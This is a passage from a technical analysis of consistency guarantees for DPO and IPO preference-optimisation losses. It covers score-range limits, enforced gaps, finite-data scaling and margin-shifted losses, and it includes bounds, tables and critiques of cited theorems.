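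Consider one pair, and let $t=|2\eta-1|$ be the majority's lead. A model that ties or misranks the pair has an expected DPO loss of at least $\log2$. The best member of $H$ improves on $\log2$ by at least $\mathcal T_{\beta c}(t)$, where $\mathcal T_B$ is the function from the classification bound in the previous section, with $\beta c$ in place of the limit $B$ on the bias. This function is convex, so the result extends from one pair to the average over pairs. Let $s$ be the surrogate regret within $H$ plus the surrogate minimisability gap. Then the ranking regret within $H$ is at most $\mathcal T_{\beta c}^{-1}(s)$, and a simpler but slightly looser form is

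$$\text{ranking regret within } H\;\le\;\max\Big(\sqrt{2s},\ \frac{4s}{\beta c}\Big).$$

The first term is the familiar square root. The second tends to infinity as $c$ shrinks, so the bound becomes empty in the limit, as the theorem requires.

Mao and colleagues prove bounds of the same form for other losses. For the hinge loss with threshold 1 and linear models, their bound is $s/\min(W\gamma,1)$, where $\gamma$ is a minimum distance between the two inputs. They guarantee this distance by letting the model abstain on closer pairs. The product $W\gamma$ plays the role of $c$.

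The table gives values at $\beta=1$. The second and third columns show the regret of a tied model on a pair with unanimous raters and a score range of exactly $c$. The last column shows how small $s$ must be for DPO to guarantee a ranking regret of at most 1 percentage point.

| Smallest achievable difference $c$ | DPO regret of a tied model | IPO regret of a tied model | DPO: $s$ needed for 1 point |
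|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.250 | 0.000050 |
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.000050 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0099 | 0.000038 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.000005 |

The requirement in the last column hardly changes until $c$ falls below about 0.02. Because of near-ties in the labels, the square-root bound already requires a very small regret for a 1-point guarantee, so a narrow score range makes the requirement stricter only when the range is very narrow. Looser guarantees are affected at larger values of $c$.

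DPO depends on $\beta$ and $c$ only through their product, so a small $\beta$ has the same effect as a small $c$. With $\beta=0.1$, a range of 0.01 in $u$ gives the DPO values in the last row.

### One hard pair among many easy ones

An H-consistency bound must hold for every distribution, so one bad distribution is enough to make it empty. The proof uses an extreme one, in which every comparison is the same hard pair. Real preference data contain many kinds of pairs, and hard pairs can add to the error only in proportion to how often they occur.

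The previous calculation makes this precise. Let $p_c$ be the share of comparisons on which the score range is smaller than $c$. At worst, the model misranks all of them. The bound still applies to the others, so

$$\text{ranking regret within } H\;\le\;p_c+\max\Big(\sqrt{2s},\ \frac{4s}{\beta c}\Big).$$

Suppose $\beta=1$, $s=0.001$, and 2% of comparisons have a range below 0.1. The ranking regret is then at most $0.02+0.045$, or 6.5 percentage points. We can try several values of $c$ and keep the smallest bound. This bound does not contradict the theorem, because it includes $p_c$, which depends on the distribution, and a standard H-consistency bound has no such term.

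Suppose the distribution is fixed, the minimisability gap is zero and every pair has a positive score range, however small. In the inequality, we can first choose $c$ so small that $p_c$ is negligible, and then reduce the surrogate regret until the second term is negligible too. The ranking regret within $H$ therefore still goes to zero as DPO's surrogate regret does, but the theorem rules out a single rate that holds for all such distributions. Without knowing how the score ranges are distributed, we can't tell how small the surrogate regret must be to guarantee a given ranking regret.

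Whether errors on hard pairs matter depends on why the pairs are hard. If two responses are paraphrases, raters have little reason to prefer one consistently, and misranking them does almost no harm. The theorem's example requires two responses that the model can barely separate but that raters distinguish every time. Two long calculations that differ only in a minus sign could be such a pair, if the model represents them almost identically.

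### A small regret is not a small loss

Mohri and Zhong summarize their ICML 2026 paper with two statements that are false for DPO if read literally. In the abstract, they write, "Minimizing the surrogate loss to zero can leave the true ranking error arbitrarily high". In a summary for general readers, they write that a model can appear to perform perfectly on the surrogate and still rank responses incorrectly, by making its score differences vanishingly small.

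They conflict with the inequality that the previous section used for classes containing a perfect ranker. A tied or misranked pair has a DPO loss of at least $\log2$, so

$$R(h)\;\le\;\frac{R_{\text{DPO}}(h)}{\log2}\;\approx\;1.44\,R_{\text{DPO}}(h).$$

This inequality holds for every model, every hypothesis set and every distribution. If the expected DPO loss is 0.1, the ranking error is at most 14.4%, and if the loss is 0.01, the error is at most 1.44%. As the loss goes to zero, so does the ranking error. The inequality is also the zero-margin case of one in Mohri and Zhong's own analysis of margins. For IPO, a tied or misranked pair has a loss of at least $1/(4\beta^2)$, so the ranking error is at most $4\beta^2$ times the expected IPO loss.

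The theorem is about regret within $H$, not the loss itself. In the numerical example the regret is 0.005, but the loss is 0.693, the value at which DPO training starts. No member of the class gets below 0.688 on that pair. Shrinking the score differences pushes the loss towards $\log2$ rather than lowering it, so the training curve would look stuck there. Right after the proof, Mohri and Zhong correctly describe the result as a small estimation error, meaning regret within $H$.

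The loss-value bound is empty once the loss reaches $\log 2$, and disagreement among raters can keep the loss high however good the model is. If every pair splits raters 80 to 20, the lowest possible DPO loss is 0.50. The bound then guarantees only that the ranking error is at most 72%, although a model that reaches that loss has an error of 20%. The bound is therefore useful mainly when raters nearly always agree. It also applies to the expected loss on new comparisons, so a near-zero training loss guarantees good ranking only on the training pairs.

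### Why the square-root bound still holds

The square-root bound of Wills and colleagues also covers models from an equicontinuous class, so it seems to contradict the theorem. With a DPO regret of 0.005, the bound would put the model's accuracy within $\sqrt{2\times0.005}=0.1$ of the best possible, but the model in the example gets everything wrong.

But the square-root bound uses the regret over all functions, not the regret within $H$. Since raters are unanimous on the pair, an unrestricted function can bring the DPO loss to zero, and the regret of the zero function is 0.693. The bound is then $\sqrt{2\times0.693}\approx1.18$, which is true but uninformative. Splitting that regret as Zhang does gives

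$$\underbrace{0.693}_{\text{over all functions}}=\underbrace{0.005}_{\text{within } H}+\underbrace{0.688}_{\text{best member of } H}.$$

According to the theorem, the first part alone implies nothing about the ranking. The square-root bound requires the sum to be small, and if the sum is small, the model ranks well whether or not its class is equicontinuous.

The second part disappears when some member of $H$ matches the raters' log-odds on every pair. The two regrets are then equal, and the square-root bound also holds within $H$. Such a class can still have hard pairs, but they do little harm. If no member can score two responses more than 0.01 apart and one member matches the raters exactly, then at $\beta=1$ the raters split at most 50.25 to 49.75 on that pair, and misranking it raises the ranking error by at most half a percentage point. A hard pair can cause serious damage only if the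 raters' preference is much stronger than any model in $H$ can represent.

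## Cases where the guarantee returns: enforced score gaps and finite data

Hard pairs are a problem because a model can misrank them with almost no increase in surrogate regret. Forbidding small score differences makes that increase larger, and so does letting scores grow without limit. Mohri and Zhong prove a guarantee for each approach.

### When every model keeps a gap

Fix a number $\gamma>0$ and suppose that:

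- every member of $H$ scores any two different responses to a prompt at least $\gamma$ apart;
- for every pair, some member has a score difference of exactly $\gamma$ and another has exactly $-\gamma$.

For a convex, non-increasing $\Phi$, Theorem 5.1 then states that

$$R(h)-R^*(H)+M(H)\;\le\;\frac{R_\Phi(h)-R_\Phi^*(H)+M_\Phi(H)}{\Phi(-\gamma)-\Phi(\gamma)}.$$

The proof needs only one pair. Let raters prefer $y$ with probability $\eta\ge1/2$, so that a mistake costs $2\eta-1$ in ranking error. Ties are impossible, so a model that misranks the pair has $u\le-\gamma$. The expected loss $C_\eta(u)$ is convex and its slope at zero, $(2\eta-1)\Phi'(0)$, is not positive. It therefore cannot fall as $u$ moves further below zero, and the mistake has an expected loss of at least $\eta\Phi(-\gamma)+(1-\eta)\Phi(\gamma)$. The member with a difference of exactly $+\gamma$ has $\eta\Phi(\gamma)+(1-\eta)\Phi(-\gamma)$.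 Subtracting gives a surrogate regret of at least

$$(2\eta-1)\big(\Phi(-\gamma)-\Phi(\gamma)\big),$$

and averaging over pairs gives the theorem.

Since $1+e^{\beta\gamma}=e^{\beta\gamma}(1+e^{-\beta\gamma})$, the DPO losses at $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ differ by exactly $\beta\gamma$. This difference is the denominator, so the coefficient is $1/(\beta\gamma)$. The same expression appeared in the previous section, where capping score differences at $\varepsilon$ meant that a mistake added at most $\beta\varepsilon$ to the surrogate regret. Here, the enforced gap means that a mistake adds at least $\beta\gamma$.

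With $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=5$, the linear bound has a coefficient of 2. To guarantee a ranking regret of at most 1 percentage point, the surrogate regret plus its gap must fall to 0.005, compared with 0.00005 under the square-root bound. The rate is linear because no member of $H$ can keep $u$ close to zero on a near-even pair.

The theorem as stated requires a non-increasing loss, so it does not cover IPO. But the argument above uses only convexity and the slope at zero, and IPO meets both conditions. For IPO, the denominator is $2\gamma/\beta$, so the coefficient is $\beta/(2\gamma)$.

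Mohri and Zhong read the DPO coefficient as showing that a larger gap makes surrogate minimisation more effective. This is true of regret within $H$, but a larger gap also makes the class worse. On a pair that splits raters evenly, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=2$, every member of $H$ has an expected DPO loss of at least 1.13, while scoring the two responses equally would give 0.69. Regret within $H$ doesn't include this extra loss because every member incurs it.

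A non-vacuous bound doesn't require an enforced gap either. The calculation at the end of the last section assumed only that models *can* reach score differences up to some $c$ on each pair, and it gave a square-root rate for small regrets. Enforcing a gap, which rules out small differences, improves the rate to linear.

### Which models can keep a gap

Mohri and Zhong raise the main objection themselves. Suppose a continuous path joins any two prompts, and the model's scores vary continuously with the prompt. If the model prefers "Yes" to "No" on one question and "No" to "Yes" on another, then by the intermediate value theorem the score difference is zero somewhere on the path between them, which violates the gap. A continuous model that keeps the gap must therefore prefer "Yes" on every question or "No" on every question.

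They list three kinds of model that escape:

- models with one fixed ranking of responses for all prompts;
- decision trees and other models whose scores jump at boundaries;
- networks whose scores are always multiples of $\gamma$.

The last kind needs a further condition, since two responses with the same quantised score have a gap of zero.

The objection doesn't strictly apply to text, because prompts are strings of tokens with no continuous path between them, but two simpler objections do. First, if a prompt has $N$ possible responses and all their scores are at least $\gamma$ apart, the highest and lowest differ by at least $(N-1)\gamma$. With only 1,000 responses and $\gamma=0.1$, that is 99.9, so a DPO policy would have to change the odds between those two responses by a factor of about $10^{43}$. The proof uses the gap only on pairs that occur in the data, which weakens this objection.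 Second, DPO training usually starts from the reference policy, where every score difference is zero, so it begins outside the class.

Mohri and Zhong accept that the hard constraint is too restrictive for practical deep learning. They use the theorem to motivate a softer version that puts the margin in the loss.

### Finitely many pairs and unlimited scores

The other guarantee, Theorem 5.5, leaves the models free and restricts the data. Write the policy as $\pi(y\mid x)\propto e^{z(x,y)}$, where the $z$ values are its *logits*. The theorem assumes that:

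- the data contain finitely many distinct pairs;
- raters are unanimous on each pair, and the preferences don't contradict one another;
- some member of $H$ gives the preferred response the higher logit on every pair;
- multiplying a member's logits by any positive number gives another member.

Under these assumptions, driving the DPO loss to zero drives the ranking error to exactly zero. A direct argument takes two steps.

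**The lowest loss in $H$ is zero.** Take the member that gets every pair right. With finitely many pairs, its smallest logit lead $\delta$ is positive. Multiply its logits by $\alpha$. The normalising constant cancels within each pair, so

$$u=\alpha\,(z_w-z_l)-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\;\ge\;\alpha\delta-C,$$

where $C$ is the largest reference log-ratio in the data. As $\alpha$ grows, every score difference goes to infinity and the expected DPO loss goes to zero.

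A model ranks every pair correctly if its expected DPO loss is below $p\log 2$, where $p$ is the frequency of the rarest pair. This is because a tied or misranked pair has a loss of at least $\log 2$, so it adds at least $p\log 2$ to the expected loss.

Mohri and Zhong finish the proof differently, by applying the $1/(\beta\gamma)$ coefficient and letting $\gamma$ grow with the logits. But that coefficient applies only when every member of $H$ keeps the gap, which is generally not true of a class that allows logits to shrink as well as grow. Their proof also states that the preferred response's probability tends to 1, which fails if some third response has a higher logit. Neither slip affects the conclusion, because the ranking depends only on the ratio within each pair.

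The threshold is hard to meet. In the Llama-3-8B experiment from the last section, standard DPO reached a loss of about 0.17 on 100 training pairs. Guaranteeing that all of them are ranked correctly would require a loss below $\log 2/100\approx0.0069$. A loss of 0.17 guarantees only that at most 24 are wrong. With 60,000 equally frequent pairs, the threshold is about 0.000012. Reaching it with the same score difference on every pair would require a difference of about 114 at $\beta=0.1$, which would reduce the odds of the rejected response against the preferred one by a factor of about $10^{49}$. The ranking may be correct long before that, but the loss alone does not establish it.

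### Why the two theorems do not conflict

The negative theorem assumes an equicontinuous class, and the last section showed that a regular class with freely scalable scores is never equicontinuous.

The reference policy, which ties every pair, illustrates the effect. When score differences cannot exceed 0.01, a tie has a DPO regret of only 0.005. When scores are unlimited, the best attainable loss is zero, so the tie's regret is its full loss of 0.693.

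Finite data would not be enough to restore the guarantee without the scaling. In the earlier example of A, B, Y and X, DPO tied A and B when the scores were limited to a range of 2, even though raters were unanimous on all four pairs.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on which finite set the theorem refers to. If the set is the training data, the theorem guarantees that a policy with a low enough loss ranks the training pairs correctly, but it implies nothing about new prompts. If the set is every pair of responses that a language model could produce, it is still finite, but its rarest pair has such a low probability that no training run could reach a low enough loss.

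### What unlimited scores do to the policy

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to prevent exactly this growth in the scores. Their argument starts from a pair on which one response always wins. Bradley-Terry can give it a 100% chance of winning only if the reward difference is infinite, and the DPO loss accordingly keeps falling as $u$ grows. By the definition of $u$,

$$\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\;e^{-u},$$

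and as $u$ goes to infinity the right-hand side goes to zero. Since $\pi(y_w\mid x)$ is at most 1, the rejected response's probability must go to zero as well. None of this depends on $\beta$, which DPO's derivation introduced as the strength of the pull towards the reference policy.

IPO's loss on the same pair is lowest at $u=1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond it, so the odds of the rejected response against the preferred one settle at $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$ times their reference value. The table shows the probability of the less popular response when a prompt has only two responses and the reference policy gives each 50%.

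| $\beta$ | DPO, 80–20 split | DPO, unanimous | IPO, 80–20 split | IPO, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001% | 0 | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 42.6% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 46.5% | 0 | 49.3% | 48.8% |

$\beta$ works as intended under both methods when raters disagree, but it has no effect on the DPO minimiser when they are unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe the regularisation as weakening as preferences become more certain.

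An experiment on a toy problem confirms this. The problem has three responses and one label per pair, and the labels rank the responses A, B, C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put all its probability on A at every regularisation strength tested. IPO's policy stayed close to the uniform reference under strong regularisation. Solving the least-squares problem for these labels gives IPO probabilities of about 45% for A, 32% for B and 23% for C at $\beta=1$.

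Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, argues more broadly that DPO's push towards an infinite log-ratio contradicts its derivation whenever rewards are finite. The criticism is right for a single recorded label but wrong for the expected loss. If 20% of raters choose the other response, their labels push $u$ back down, and the expected loss is minimized at a finite $u$.

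IPO's protection is also limited. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses but not how far each probability moves from the reference. In an example from an appendix by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the reference policy is uniform over three responses, and the data compare only two of them. At $\beta=0.1$, a policy that gives the winner about 1.5%, the loser 0.01% and the unrated third response 98.5% meets IPO's target exactly.

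### Ranking correctly or staying close

The example of A, B, Y and X meets every assumption of the finite-data theorem if scores are unlimited, so DPO learns the right order as its scores grow. The theorem doesn't extend to IPO, which can still put B ahead of A because it pulls every compared pair towards the same finite difference. IPO does this by design, to keep the policy near the reference.

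The two goals are compatible. If A, B, Y and X have scores of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the policy ranks every pair correctly while barely moving. But this policy's DPO loss is close to $\log2$, so DPO training continues well past it, and the IPO loss has its minimum elsewhere.

### How closely real data fit the assumptions

Raters often disagree. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators each gave every preference item one of four labels, which leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between two responses. All three agreed on 39.2% of items, exactly two agreed on 52.5%, and all three gave different labels on 8.3%. *TaP* (2025) reports higher agreement between human annotators, approaching 80% on 300 samples, compared with 60–75% elsewhere.

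Even 80% agreement puts a DPO loss of zero out of reach. Suppose two raters with two options agree on a random pair with probability $a$. The lowest possible expected loss on a pair is the entropy of its label, which is at least $4\eta(1-\eta)\log2$, and two raters disagree on the pair with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. Averaging over pairs gives

$$\text{expected DPO loss}\;\ge\;2(1-a)\log 2$$

for every model. At $a=0.8$ the floor is 0.28. The theorem's premise, an expected loss that goes to zero, then fails on new comparisons however large the model is.

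Some datasets show much more agreement, partly because of how their creators select the labels. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five annotations for each of about 40,000 pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They kept only the three annotations that agreed most on each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. After this filtering, they report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

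Some of the disagreement comes from individuals giving inconsistent answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 cases. They did so in 17 of the 29 cases where they had at first preferred one response only slightly. The sample is small, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar problem in two larger datasets of ratings. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

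Training data can look unanimous even when people disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that many open datasets do not have several people rate the same responses. If the true split is 80–20 and each pair has one label, one label in five favours the less popular response, and on those pairs unrestricted DPO would push the probability of the more popular response towards zero. With three labels per pair, all three would still agree on 52% of such pairs.

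Hu and colleagues show that, with one labelled pair per prompt, the minimisers of DPO's loss do not depend on the reference policy, for any $\beta$. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show that when no response appears in more than one pair, any policy minimises the loss in the limit if it gives the rejected responses zero probability and each preferred response any nonzero probability. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on responses that are absent from the data.

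Repeated responses can prevent this. Suppose three labels, one per pair, rank A over B, B over C and C over A. No logits fit all three, so the theorem's assumption fails. The DPO loss is then lowest when all three score differences are zero, which leaves the relative odds of the three responses at their reference values.

In mathematics, preferences are certain because one answer is correct and the other is not. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that DPO does harm there by pushing the two solutions' scores apart without limit. A correct and an incorrect solution often share many tokens, so suppressing the incorrect one can damage the model's performance more generally.

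In practice, people stop training long before the scores become extreme. If $u$ were a free parameter under gradient descent with very small steps, the time needed to reach a given value would be

$$t=\frac{e^{\beta u}+\beta u-1}{\beta^2},$$

so once $\beta u$ is large, each further unit takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. This is why early stopping helps, and why Fisch and colleagues say that $\beta$ can limit the speed of the collapse but not its destination. They also find a drawback in a simplified model that treats a response as a bag of words. The preferred response loses probability fastest when it resembles the rejected one, so a single stopping time has to balance damage on similar pairs against too little learning on distinct ones.

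Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF avoids much of the problem because its separate reward model is regularised and never fits the infinite rewards. Early stopping has a similar effect on DPO, but because it limits how far the scores can grow, the hypothesis set is no longer closed under scaling and the finite-data theorem does not apply.

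## Margin-shifted losses, and whether IPO has a better guarantee than DPO

Since ordinary fine-tuning satisfies neither guarantee's assumptions, Mohri and Zhong leave the model class alone and put the margin into the loss. For a margin $\gamma$, the *margin-shifted loss* is

$$\Phi_\gamma(u)=\Phi(u-\gamma),$$

where $u$ is the score difference in favour of the recorded choice. For DPO this is $\log(1+e^{-\beta(u-\gamma)})$. With $\beta=\gamma=1$, a tied pair has a loss of 1.313 instead of 0.693, and the preferred response has to lead by 1 before the loss falls to 0.693. The shift keeps a convex loss convex, so training works as before. SimPO and the hinge loss in SLiC-HF already contain a fixed margin.

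Mohri and Zhong conclude that a margin restores the consistency that plain DPO lacks. They also conclude that losses with heavier tails, among which they count IPO's, have better guarantees than DPO's when a model's score range is limited. Both conclusions rest on one short inequality.

### The bound and its proof

Theorem 6.2 assumes that $\Phi$ is non-negative and non-increasing and that $\Phi(-\gamma)>0$. If a model ties or misranks a pair, then $u\le0$, so $u-\gamma\le-\gamma$ and the shifted loss is at least $\Phi(-\gamma)$. If it ranks the pair correctly, the ranking error is 0 and the loss is at least 0. Either way, the ranking error on the pair is at most $\Phi(u-\gamma)/\Phi(-\gamma)$. Averaging over prompts, pairs and labels gives

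$$R(h)\;\le\;\frac{R_{\Phi_\gamma}(h)}{\Phi(-\gamma)}.$$

Call the right-hand side the *normalised loss*. It equals 1 for a model that ties every pair, whatever the margin.

The theorem presents the same inequality in terms of regret:

$$R(h)-R^*(H)+M(H)\;\le\;\frac{R_{\Phi_\gamma}(h)-R_{\Phi_\gamma}^*(H)+M_{\Phi_\gamma}(H)}{\Phi(-\gamma)}+A_\gamma(H).$$

The new term is the *approximation gap*,

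$$A_\gamma(H)=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\inf_{h\in H}C_{\Phi_\gamma}(h)\big]}{\Phi(-\gamma)}-\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{h\in H}C(h)\Big],$$

where $C_{\Phi_\gamma}(h)$ and $C(h)$ are the expected shifted loss and ranking error on a single pair. The gap is the lowest normalised loss that $H$ can reach if we choose a member afresh for each pair, minus the lowest ranking error it can reach in the same way. It is never negative, because the normalised loss is never below the ranking error.

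The second inequality adds no information to the first. By the definition of the minimisability gap, $R^*(H)-M(H)$ is the lowest ranking error achievable on each pair, averaged over pairs. The corresponding average for the shifted loss appears twice on the right-hand side, with a minus sign in the regret and a plus sign in $A_\gamma(H)$, so it cancels. Adding $R^*(H)-M(H)$ to both sides then gives the first inequality, which does not involve $H$. The theorem therefore holds for any class, equicontinuous or not, but only because it depends on the value of the loss and not on how close the model comes to the best in $H$.

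The proof also works for losses that aren't monotone, as long as the loss on a misranked pair is never below the loss on a tie. IPO's squared loss meets this condition even though it rises again beyond its target, so the inequality covers IPO too. With no extra margin, the inequality becomes $R(h)\le4\beta^2R_{\text{IPO}}(h)$, the bound from the section on equicontinuity.

### What the approximation gap does to the hard pair

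Take the earlier pair on which raters are unanimous but no member of $H$ can score the responses more than 0.01 apart. With $\beta=1$ and a margin of 1, the best member has a shifted DPO loss of $\log(1+e^{0.99})\approx1.306$, and a tie has a loss of 1.313. The approximation gap is therefore

$$A_1(H)=\frac{1.306}{1.313}\approx0.994.$$

The zero function has a ranking error of 1 on this pair, and its surrogate regret adds 0.006 to the bound, bringing the bound to exactly 1. The bound therefore holds, but it does not rule out a model that gets everything wrong. The gap is 0.993 at margin zero, so the margin makes it slightly larger on this pair.

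The margin also helps a little by making the loss steeper at zero, which raises the zero function's surrogate regret from 0.0050 to 0.0073. A huge margin could raise it to 0.01 but no further, because the slope of the DPO loss never exceeds $\beta$ in magnitude. Doubling the regret is not enough to matter when the score range can be arbitrarily small.

Since $A_\gamma(H)$ is an average over pairs, a few hard pairs have a limited effect on it. Suppose raters are unanimous, 2% of pairs are as hard as this one, and some member can reach a score difference of 5 on each of the others. The approximation gap at margin zero is about 0.029. This gap plays much the same role as the share $p_c$ of narrow-range pairs in the section on equicontinuity, and like $p_c$ it depends on the data.

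### What "approximate consistency" promises

Mohri and Zhong call the theorem a *$\gamma$-approximate* H-consistency bound. In ordinary consistency, perfect training leads to the lowest ranking error in the class. Here, perfect training leads only to

$$R(h)\;\le\;\frac{R_{\Phi_\gamma}^*(H)}{\Phi(-\gamma)},$$

so the ranking error is at most the lowest normalised loss in $H$. If that number is 0.3, the promise is an error of at most 30%, even if $H$ contains a perfect ranker. More data and longer training can't lower it.

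Disagreement among raters puts a floor under this number. Suppose a share $\eta\ge1/2$ of raters prefers the more popular response, and let $u$ be the score difference in its favour. The expected shifted loss is

$$(1-\eta)\big[\Phi(u-\gamma)+\Phi(-u-\gamma)\big]+(2\eta-1)\Phi(u-\gamma).$$

If $\Phi$ is convex, the bracket is at least $2\Phi(-\gamma)$. The last term is nonnegative, so the normalised loss is at least $2(1-\eta)$, twice the error of a perfect ranker, for every convex loss, margin and model class.

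If every pair splits raters 80 to 20, the bound cannot go below 40%. DPO gets close to 40% only at large margins. With unlimited scores and $\beta=1$, its lowest normalised loss is 0.72 at margin zero, 0.65 at margin 1 and 0.44 at margin 10. A margin therefore improves the guarantee but still leaves it weak. The square-root bound is much better here because it guarantees an error of exactly 20% once the DPO regret over all functions reaches zero.

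Mohri and Zhong also try to measure how far real models fall short of a margin. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and counted the test pairs on which the learned score difference exceeded a target. DPO reached the target on 58.0% of pairs and SimPO on 63.0%. These percentages are only loosely related to the gap $A_\gamma(H)$, which describes the best that any member of $H$ could do on each pair. Each percentage comes from a single trained model, which may fall short of that best because training was incomplete or because the labels conflict.

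### Is a margin necessary?

The theorems don't show that a margin is necessary for H-consistency, although Mohri and Zhong write in their conclusion that it is both necessary and sufficient. The paper's summary for general readers also calls the gap mathematically necessary.

The argument sets the negative theorem for plain DPO beside the positive theorem for shifted DPO. But the two theorems are about different kinds of bound. The negative theorem rules out a bound that has only regrets and minimisability gaps. The positive theorem adds an approximation gap. A fair comparison treats both losses the same way:

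| | Bound without an approximation gap, equicontinuous class | Bound with an approximation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | Vacuous | Holds, coefficient $1/\log2$ |
| Shifted DPO | Vacuous | Holds, coefficient $1/\Phi(-\gamma)$ |

The lower left entry follows because a shifted loss is still continuous and non-increasing, so the negative theorem also applies to $\Phi_\gamma$. The upper right entry is the new theorem at $\gamma=0$, where the same proof works if $\Phi(0)>0$. Mohri and Zhong state this zero-margin bound in their proposition on exponential losses.

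Their finite-data theorem is a second counterexample, since it concerns plain DPO. The large score differences there result from training, not from a requirement of the loss.

Proposition 7.1 shows that the approximation gap disappears if $H$ contains a perfect ranker and is closed under scaling, because the best shifted loss in $H$ is then zero at any finite margin, including margin zero. Plain DPO already had a guarantee in these classes, so the proposition gives no reason to add a margin.

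A margin can also be justified by how people choose, independently of consistency. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives preference losses from a theory of human choice in which people may decline to choose, and its framework allows margins. For example, a margin $\gamma$ could fit if a rater picks a response that leads by $v$ with probability $\sigma(v-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=1$, two equally good responses would each be picked 27% of the time, and the rater would make no choice in the remaining 46% of cases.

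### Tightness, and losses on which a margin does nothing

Proposition 6.4 shows that the coefficient $1/\Phi(-\gamma)$ is the smallest possible. Suppose all the data is on one unanimous pair, and $H$ contains the zero function and models with arbitrarily large score differences in the correct direction. If $\Phi(t)$ tends to zero as $t$ grows, the infimum of the shifted loss is zero, so the approximation gap and both minimisability gaps are zero. The zero function has a ranking error of 1 and a shifted loss of $\Phi(-\gamma)$, so any valid coefficient $C'$ must satisfy $1\le C'\,\Phi(-\gamma)$.

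The coefficient $1/\Phi(-\gamma)$ falls as the margin grows, so it is more of a benefit than a cost of enforcing a margin, as Mohri and Zhong describe it. For DPO with $\beta=1$, it is 1.44 at margin zero, 0.76 at margin 1 and 0.20 at margin 5. However, a larger margin also makes the shifted loss larger. Tightness concerns only the coefficient, and the bound as a whole can still be loose, as with the 80–20 pairs.

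For the exponential loss $\Phi(u)=e^{-u}$, the two effects cancel completely. The shift gives

$$e^{-(u-\gamma)}=e^{\gamma}e^{-u},$$

which multiplies every loss by the same constant. The best model doesn't change, and dividing by $\Phi(-\gamma)=e^\gamma$ removes the constant from the bound. Proposition 6.3 records this as a failure of the exponential loss.

Something similar happens to other losses when scores can be scaled freely. The *polynomial hinge* of degree $k$ is $\max(0,1-u)^k$, which includes the ordinary hinge ($k=1$), the squared hinge ($k=2$) and the cubic hinge ($k=3$). After a shift, its normalised value is

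$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{u}{1+\gamma}\Big)^k.$$

The margin only rescales $u$ in the loss. If $H$ is closed under scaling, multiplying every score by $1+\gamma$ undoes the shift, so the best attainable bound is the same at every margin.

A shift has the same effect on IPO, because it moves the target from $1/(2\beta)$ to $1/(2\beta)+\gamma$. IPO with $\beta=1$ and a margin of 1 has a target of 1.5, the same as plain IPO with $\beta=1/3$. IPO does not enforce the gap that consistency requires, although Mohri and Zhong treat its built-in target as a margin and attribute its empirical robustness to enforcing that gap. When raters split evenly on a pair, IPO's best score difference is zero. The negative theorem applies to both IPO and DPO.

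The DPO loss changes shape when shifted. Well above the margin, it is approximately exponential, so a shift has little effect on the bound there. Below the margin, it is nearly linear. Most of a margin's possible effect on DPO comes from the region between these two.

### When a margin improves the DPO bound

A margin can tighten the bound if raters are unanimous and the model's score range is comfortably larger than the margin. Suppose some member of $H$ ranks every pair correctly with a score difference of $K$, the largest that $H$ can produce. The lowest shifted loss is then $\Phi(K-\gamma)$. If training stops with a surrogate regret of $\varepsilon$, the bound on the ranking error is

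$$B(\gamma)=\frac{\varepsilon}{\Phi(-\gamma)}+\frac{\Phi(K-\gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)}.$$

The table uses $K=5$, $\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ at every margin.

| Margin $\gamma$ | Regret term | Approximation gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.072 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.138 | 0.148 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.506 |

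A moderate margin lowers the guaranteed error from 8.2% to 4.6%, and the best margin is about 1.8. A margin equal to the score range already gives a worse guarantee than no margin.

Mohri and Zhong give a formula for the best margin,

$$\gamma^*\approx K+\frac1\beta\log\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta K}.$$

Here it yields $5+\log 0.01\approx0.39$, and the bound at that margin is 0.066. The mistake comes in at the last step. Their derivation first reaches the equation

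$$e^{-\beta(K-\gamma)}(\beta\gamma-1)=\varepsilon,$$

whose solution for these values is 2.00, close to the true optimum. To solve it in closed form, they assume that the margin is large and close to $K$, and replace $\beta\gamma-1$ by $\beta K$. In this example, that replaces 1 by 5. The answer of 0.39 then contradicts the assumption used to get it. At $\varepsilon=0.03$ the formula gives a negative margin, although the best one is about 1.5.

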